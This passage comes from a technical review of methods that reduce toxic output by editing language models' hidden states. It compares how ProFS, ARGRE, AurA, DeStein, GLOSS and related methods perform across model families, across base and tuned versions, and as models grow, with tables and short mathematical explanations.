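The activation function is a possible explanation because it differs between families. OPT, GPT-J and GPT-2 have simple MLP layers, while LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma have gated ones. This difference matters for methods that rescale single neurons, as AurA's weaker results on Mistral and LLaMA-2 suggested. It matters less for ProFS, which edits the layer's output after the neuron activations are computed. ProFS did poorly on OPT and GPT-J, but its best result in ARGRE's experiments was a 49% reduction on GPT-2 Medium, which also has simple layers, so the activation function alone can't explain the pattern.

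Normalisation affects how much an edit of a given size matters. Transformers rescale a hidden state before they use it, so its direction matters more than its length. Suppose an edit adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to the hidden state. This turns a state of length 10 by about 11 degrees, but a state of length 100 by about 1 degree. A projection avoids this problem because it removes the same fraction of a state regardless of its length.

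ARGRE has a version of this problem, because its shift closes a token's shortfall in score exactly only if the score rises by 1 for each unit moved. If a roughly linear score rises by s instead, then

remaining shortfall = (1 − s) × original shortfall

The shift leaves 60% of the shortfall when s = 0.4 and 10% when s = 0.9. The value of s depends on the model's hidden states and on the score network trained on them, so the same settings can produce edits of very different strength across models. This could explain the result on OPT. Reporting the share of the shortfall that the shift closes in each model would test this explanation.

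This explanation fits the damage to Gemma less well. A difference of means is longer in a model with longer hidden states, so it adjusts to the model's scale unless someone rescales it. The cause of the damage to Gemma remains unclear.

Training data probably matter too, though perhaps not through the amount of toxic text, since OPT, Mistral and LLaMA-7B started out about equally toxic but responded differently to editing. TinyLlama, which uses the Llama 2 design, is built much like Llama-3.2-3B, but the layers selected for editing were at opposite ends of the two models. Because the designs are so similar, the difference most likely comes from training or size, though it could also come from noise in the selection method.

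The calibration data may suit some models better than others. ProFS, GLOSS and ARGRE all use toxic texts generated by PPLM, a method developed for GPT-2. In DeStein's tests, GPT-2 Large benefited from contrast pairs based on text it had generated itself. If that holds generally, the shared pairs favour GPT-2, which might partly explain why ProFS works so well on GPT-2 Medium. Generating toxic texts separately with each model would show how much this matters.

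Tuning is the hardest cause to rule out because it can hide differences between model families as well as create them. A method tuned separately for each model may look equally effective on all of them, and a method tuned on one model may seem to fail on another when it only needs a different editing strength. Plotting toxicity against perplexity for each family over a range of strengths would distinguish these cases.

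### Base models and their tuned versions

Models from different families differ in almost every way, but a base model and its tuned version share a design and most of their training, so comparing them isolates the effect of tuning. Xiao and colleagues tested two such pairs, in which the tuned versions are marked SFT (supervised fine-tuning).

| Method | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-SFT | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B-SFT |
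|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGRE | 57% | 59% | 58% | 59% |
| GenARM | 50% | 46% | 45% | 39% |
| ProFS | 30% | 29% | 35% | 26% |
| Re-Control | 22% | 22% | 25% | 26% |

ARGRE and Re-Control were about as effective after tuning as before. GenARM became somewhat less effective on both tuned models, as did ProFS on the tuned LLaMA. These differences are less certain than they appear in the table, because results for LLaMA-7B-SFT varied a lot between runs. ARGRE's toxicity score on that model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs, equivalent to about 5 points of relative reduction.

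Tuning didn't reliably make the models less toxic. It lowered Mistral's toxicity score from 42.8% to 34.8% but raised LLaMA-7B's from 43.3% to 46.5%. The edits reduced toxicity in both cases, so their effect doesn't depend on whether tuning raised or lowered it.

Singh and colleagues found less favourable results for tuned models. Their projection lowered toxicity by 38% on Mistral-7B and by 34% on its tuned version, despite a higher strength on the tuned version (0.6 instead of 0.5). It also raised Wikipedia perplexity more on the tuned version (36%) than on the base model (19%). EigenShift, however, reduced toxicity more on the tuned version (37% against 31%), with a similar rise in perplexity.

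Light tuning seems to affect how well an edit works less than switching model families does. These comparisons don't cover models trained heavily to refuse abuse. Such models produce so little toxic text on ordinary prompts that a relative reduction could reflect changes in only a handful of outputs.

### Moving an edit from one model to another

A toxic direction copied from one model family to another normally wouldn't be useful, and sometimes it can't be applied at all. Hidden states have 3,584 coordinates in Gemma-2-9B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a vector from one can't be added to the other. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of coordinates, but a given coordinate doesn't represent the same thing in both models.

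To see why, take a model with hidden state h and output matrix U, and let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ = I. Replace every hidden state by Qh and the output matrix by UQᵀ. The token scores don't change:

(UQᵀ)(Qh) = Uh

If the other weights are changed to match, the rotated model produces exactly the same text as the original, leaving aside details of normalisation. However, its toxic direction is Qd instead of d, and the two may be at right angles. Training does not favour either set of coordinates, so separately trained models will generally end up with different ones.

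Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Projecting out a direction taken from another model family would then remove about 0.016², or 0.02%, of the component along the true toxic direction. The result would probably resemble the random-subspace control of Duan and colleagues, which left toxicity almost unchanged but raised perplexity.

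One remedy is to learn a translation. Run the same texts through models A and B, and fit a matrix M and a constant vector c so that

h_B ≈ M·h_A + c

Subtracting one state from another cancels the constant, so a direction d_A in the first model becomes M·d_A in the second. The two models may split the same text into different tokens, so in practice the fit would use the average state over each sentence, or the state at its last token.

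The fit doesn't need labels, but it does require running many texts through both models. If those texts include the labelled contrast pairs, the developer could compute the direction in model B directly from them. Translating an edit is more useful when the original calibration data aren't available, or when the edit relies on something that takes a lot of compute to train, such as a value function learned from hundreds of thousands of prompts. Errors in M would also matter more for a learned score than for a single direction, since the score has to be right across many states.

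Moving an edit from a base model to its tuned version is more promising, because tuning starts from the base model's weights and keeps its coordinates. In GPT-2, DPO left each set of parameters almost parallel to the original. An edit computed on the base model might therefore work on the tuned one without changes. Xiao et al. and Singh et al. had pairs of models that could have tested this, but they evaluated each version with an edit computed for that version.

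InferAligner, mentioned in the section on image-text models, applies a safety direction taken from a second model, and its results there show that such a direction can have some effect. But the two models need hidden states of the same width, and in practice such pairs often come from the same base model, so these results aren't evidence that directions transfer between families.

The calibration text can be reused across model families. The same pairs of Wikipedia sentences and PPLM outputs produced working edits for GPT-2, OPT, Mistral, LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma.

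### Mixtures of experts, state-space models and reasoning models

All the models in these comparisons are dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which replace each MLP layer with several smaller networks and choose a few of them for each token. Some edits carry over exactly in principle. If expert e has weight g_e, output matrix W_e and neuron activations m_e, then

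(I − P) Σ g_e W_e m_e = Σ g_e ((I − P)W_e) m_e

so a permanent projection only has to be applied to every expert's output matrix. Later layers will still receive altered states, however, and may choose different experts as a result. Neuron methods face a different difficulty. An expert that the model rarely chooses will process few of the calibration texts, which makes the AUROC of its neurons unreliable.

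State-space models carry information forward in a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with earlier ones. A pure state-space model has no attention heads for toxification reversal and CausalDetox to edit, and no stored keys and values for PPLM to change. Edits to the residual stream or the output matrix could still work, because these models have both.

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so an edit would act on thousands of tokens, and small errors could build up. The usual tests would not detect this. Duan and colleagues scored only the first 10 tokens of each continuation, and Singh and colleagues scored 20. The GLOSS tests included only the base versions of Qwen3, so the results don't show how GLOSS would affect a reasoning model. A useful test would score the reasoning and the final answer separately, and check whether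 the edited model still solves the problem.

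## Whether the gains hold as models grow

A model's size is its number of parameters. Larger models usually have more layers, wider hidden states and more neurons per layer, and any of these could change how well an edit works.

Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models from the same family. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ProFS, which removes a toxic subspace from each MLP layer, works less well at scale, citing a 49% reduction in toxicity on GPT-2 Medium but an average of only 28% on their four LLaMA models. The smallest LLaMA has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium, but it also has a different design and different training data. ProFS's results differ even more between OPT-6.7B (5%) and LLaMA-7B (35%), which are nearly the same size, so the change of family could explain the whole gap between GPT-2 and LLaMA.

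### AurA from 1.5 to 40 billion parameters

In 2024, Suau and colleagues tested AurA, their neuron-damping method, on models from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Falcon-40B. They tested two of the model families at two sizes each.

| Model | Toxicity | Reduction factor | Relative reduction | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 2.1 | 53% | 9.00 → 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 1.6 | 38% | 7.39 → 7.63 |
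| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 1.8 | 44% | 5.98 → 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 → 0.240 | 1.6 | 39% | 5.72 → 5.98 |

The comparison between the two MPT models depends on the measure. AurA lowered the toxicity score slightly more on MPT-30B (by 0.152) than on the smaller model (by 0.146), but the relative reduction was smaller on MPT-30B because it was more toxic to begin with. MPT-30B also had more toxicity left after the edit, mostly because of its higher starting point. Even a 44% reduction would have left it at 0.220.

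Suau and colleagues state that AurA's effectiveness holds across all scales. AurA reduced toxicity on every model, but the relative reduction was smaller on the larger model in both the Falcon and MPT families. On HONEST, a test of how often a model completes sentences in a hurtful way, the reduction was 38% for Falcon-7B and 24% for Falcon-40B, while the two MPT models had similar reductions (25% and 24%).

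The side effects were also smaller on the larger models. Perplexity rose by 6% on Falcon-7B and 3% on Falcon-40B, and by 6% on the smaller MPT model and 5% on the larger one. AurA has no strength setting, so its fixed rule may have produced a gentler edit on the larger models. If so, a stronger edit might have matched the results on the smaller ones.

Setting a tuned number of neurons to zero, which doesn't use that rule, lowered toxicity by 9% on Falcon-7B but only 2% on Falcon-40B. It lowered toxicity by 13% on both MPT models.

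### DeStein on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2

Li and colleagues also tested DeStein, which shifts attention heads along a fixed direction, on two families in 2024.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Relative reduction | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.557 → 0.203 | 64% | 27.3 → 37.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.560 → 0.322 | 43% | 18.1 → 25.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.539 → 0.296 | 45% | 17.7 → 29.2 |
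| LLaMA2-13B | 0.543 → 0.353 | 35% | 17.0 → 20.3 |

DeStein was less effective on the larger model in both families, but the GPT-2 comparison isn't fair because the edit strength was 0.38 on GPT-2 Large and 0.3 on the other models. In a smaller test on GPT-2 Large with a strength of 0.3, expected maximum toxicity was 0.270, a reduction of about 52%. The difference in strength therefore seems to explain more than half of the gap between the GPT-2 models.

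The calibration data also differed. GPT-2 Large wrote enough toxic text without a prompt to supply the contrast pairs, but the larger models rarely wrote any, so Li and colleagues prompted them with 1,000 toxic sentences from ParaDetox. However, the larger models were no less toxic in the main test, where all four scored between 0.54 and 0.56 before editing.

The two LLaMA-2 models had the same edit strength and number of pairs. Perplexity rose by 65% on the 7B model and 19% on the 13B model, so the same setting may have produced a weaker edit on the larger one. This is uncertain because Li and colleagues measured perplexity with a slightly larger model from the same family, so they may have used a different scorer for each model.

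They also attributed the poor results of toxification reversal on larger models to parameter count. On LLaMA2-7B, the method lowered expected maximum toxicity by 23% but raised perplexity from 17.7 to 84.0. They didn't report its results on GPT-2 XL, so the change of model family could equally be responsible.

### LLaMA from 7 to 30 billion parameters

Xiao and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison from 2025. Each cell gives the toxicity score, followed by the relative reduction.

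| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.3% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| ARGRE | 18.1% (58%) | 17.3% (58%) | 17.7% (58%) |
| GenARM | 23.9% (45%) | 22.3% (46%) | 23.8% (43%) |
| ProFS | 28.1% (35%) | 30.9% (26%) | 31.9% (23%) |
| Re-Control | 32.5% (25%) | 31.5% (24%) | 31.3% (25%) |

ARGRE, which uses a learned toxicity score to guide its edits, worked equally well at all three sizes with the same settings. Its side effects were also nearly identical, with the perplexity of the generated text rising by 77% or 78% and perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6% on each model. This is the best evidence that the gains from editing hidden states can hold when a model is four times larger.

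Only ProFS became clearly less effective as models grew. The remaining toxicity rose by 2.8 points between 7 and 13 billion parameters, about three times the standard error estimated from the spread between runs. It rose another 1.1 points at 30 billion, but this could be chance, since each figure averages only three runs.

ProFS's side effects changed in different directions.

| Effect of ProFS | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
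|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity | +60% | +20% | +15% |
| Perplexity of generated text | +78% | +61% | +98% |
| Average accuracy | 60.0% → 56.2% | 62.6% → 58.0% | 65.5% → 58.8% |

Accuracy on the question-answering and reasoning tests fell most on the largest model, LLaMA-30B, which scored below the unedited LLaMA-7B after the edit. ProFS was evidently strong enough to harm LLaMA-30B, although the Wikipedia figures alone would suggest that it is a weaker edit on larger models. It may have removed more useful content and less toxic content from LLaMA-30B than from the 7B model.

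### Qwen3 from 4 to 14 billion parameters

Duan and colleagues tested ProFS, DPO and their own subspace method, GLOSS, on three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives relative reductions in toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and PolygloToxicityPrompts (PTP), then the rise in Wikipedia perplexity.

| Method and measure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOSS, RTP | 44% | 44% | 54% |
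| ProFS, RTP | 41% | 30% | 52% |
| DPO, RTP | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| GLOSS, PTP | 51% | 78% | 56% |
| ProFS, PTP | 44% | 37% | 51% |
| DPO, PTP | 43% | 39% | 33% |
| GLOSS, perplexity | +18% | +7% | +5% |
| ProFS, perplexity | +24% | +18% | +11% |

ProFS reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by 30% on the 8B model and 52% on the 14B model, whereas on LLaMA its reduction shrank as the models grew. The improvement with size isn't steady, because ProFS did better on the 4B model than on the 8B one. GLOSS worked best on the 14B model with one set of prompts and on the 8B model with the other.

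For both GLOSS and ProFS, the rise in Wikipedia perplexity shrinks steadily as the models grow, but no other measure changes steadily with size. The LLaMA results show that a smaller rise in perplexity doesn't guarantee that larger models keep more of their other abilities.

### Why ProFS gets worse on LLaMA and better on Qwen3

ProFS lowered toxicity by 26% on LLaMA-13B and by 52% on Qwen3-14B, although the two models are about the same size. The number of contrast pairs can't easily explain the difference, because Xiao and colleagues used 2,000 pairs on LLaMA while Duan and colleagues used 500 on Qwen3, and more pairs should have helped.

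The length of the scored text is also an unlikely cause. Duan and colleagues score the first 10 generated tokens, as the original ProFS tests did. Xiao and colleagues say they follow the ProFS experimental settings, and their score for unedited GPT-2 Medium, 48.0%, matches the one in the original ProFS paper. Both teams used Detoxify as the classifier.

The settings are a more likely explanation, since only Duan and colleagues tuned ProFS for each model. They removed 5 directions per layer from Qwen3-4B and 10 from the two larger models, and changed which layers they edited.

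Their fluency scores suggest that these choices made the edits very different in strength. The score measures how varied the model's short word sequences are, so it falls when the text becomes repetitive. ProFS lowered it by 18% on the 4B model, 3% on the 8B model and 16% on the 14B model. ProFS also reduced toxicity most on the two models whose fluency fell most, so the weak result on Qwen3-8B may only reflect a gentler edit.

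The choice of layers may have contributed to this. Duan and colleagues list the edited layers as 15 to 36 for the 4B model, 10 to 28 for the 8B model and 25 to 48 for the 14B model. Qwen3-14B has only 40 layers, so the last range can't be right as printed. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so if its range is correct, ProFS left the last eight unedited, and those layers could have added toxic content back to the residual stream. However, GLOSS also stopped at layer 28 on the 8B model and did no worse than on the 4B model.

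Qwen3-8B might also be harder to detoxify on these prompts. DPO, which doesn't remove a subspace, had its weakest RealToxicityPrompts result on the same model.

A difference between the families could still explain part of the conflict. Testing this would require tuning ProFS on all three LLaMA models and comparing the results at equal loss of accuracy. Until that is done, the decline on LLaMA is evidence that ProFS's default settings don't transfer well to larger models, but not good evidence that subspace edits in general stop working.

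### Reasons to expect a size effect

Redundancy is one reason to expect edits to weaken as models grow. A larger model has more neurons and attention heads that can contribute to toxic output, so an edit to some of them may leave more of the others active. This would fit AurA's smaller reductions and the failure of zeroing on Falcon-40B.

Redundancy could also explain why ARGRE, GenARM and Re-Control held up on LLaMA while ProFS did not. The first three act after every layer's contribution has been added, so no later component can bypass them. However, GLOSS edits the inner layers, and it did at least as well on Qwen3-14B as on Qwen3-4B with both sets of prompts. Redundancy therefore doesn't always make such edits ineffective, at least up to that size.

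Another possible problem is that wider hidden states make a direction harder to estimate. Suppose the difference within each contrast pair is a toxic direction u plus random noise with variance s² in each of D coordinates. Averaged over n pairs, the noise has an expected squared length of Ds²/n. The cosine similarity between the average difference and u then satisfies

cos² ≈ ‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + Ds²/n)

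Projecting out the estimated direction removes this share of the component along u. The hidden state has D = 2,560 coordinates in Qwen3-4B and D = 5,120 in Qwen3-14B. If the share were 90% in the smaller model and u stayed the same length, doubling D would lower the share to 82%, and doubling the number of pairs would restore it to 90%. If the toxic difference also spreads over more coordinates and ‖u‖² doubles, the share stays at 90% without more pairs.

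Duan and colleagues varied the number of pairs for GLOSS, which gives a rough test of this argument. The table shows relative reductions in toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Contrast pairs | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 13% |
| 100 | 15% | 22% |
| 200 | 28% | 53% |
| 500 | 44% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 45% | 54% |

GLOSS needed fewer pairs on the 14B model than on the 8B model, even though the 14B model has wider hidden states, so width was evidently not the main constraint. With 200 pairs, GLOSS had nearly reached its full effect on the 14B model but was still far from it on the 8B model.

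This result fits a third idea, that toxic directions are clearer in more capable models. Duan and colleagues propose it because Qwen3-14B resisted attack prompts better than the smaller models after the GLOSS edit. But GLOSS lowered toxicity about equally in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by 17% and 15% respectively with 100 pairs, and by 44% in both with 500 pairs.

Removing GLOSS's ranking step, which filters out bad candidates, lowered the relative reduction by 4 points on the 4B model, 10 on the 8B model and 7 on the 14B model. The need for filtering therefore didn't shrink with size, although clearer directions should have reduced it.

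### The largest models tested

Falcon-40B is the largest model in any of these experiments, followed by LLaMA-30B and MPT-30B. All three are base models from 2023. The largest model tested from a newer family is Qwen3-14B, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested GLOSS on anything larger. GenARM's test on a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't extend this range, because GenARM doesn't edit hidden states.

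The larger Falcon model is less than six times the size of the smaller one. Predicting how AurA would work on a model with 400 billion parameters would mean extrapolating by another factor of ten from two data points.
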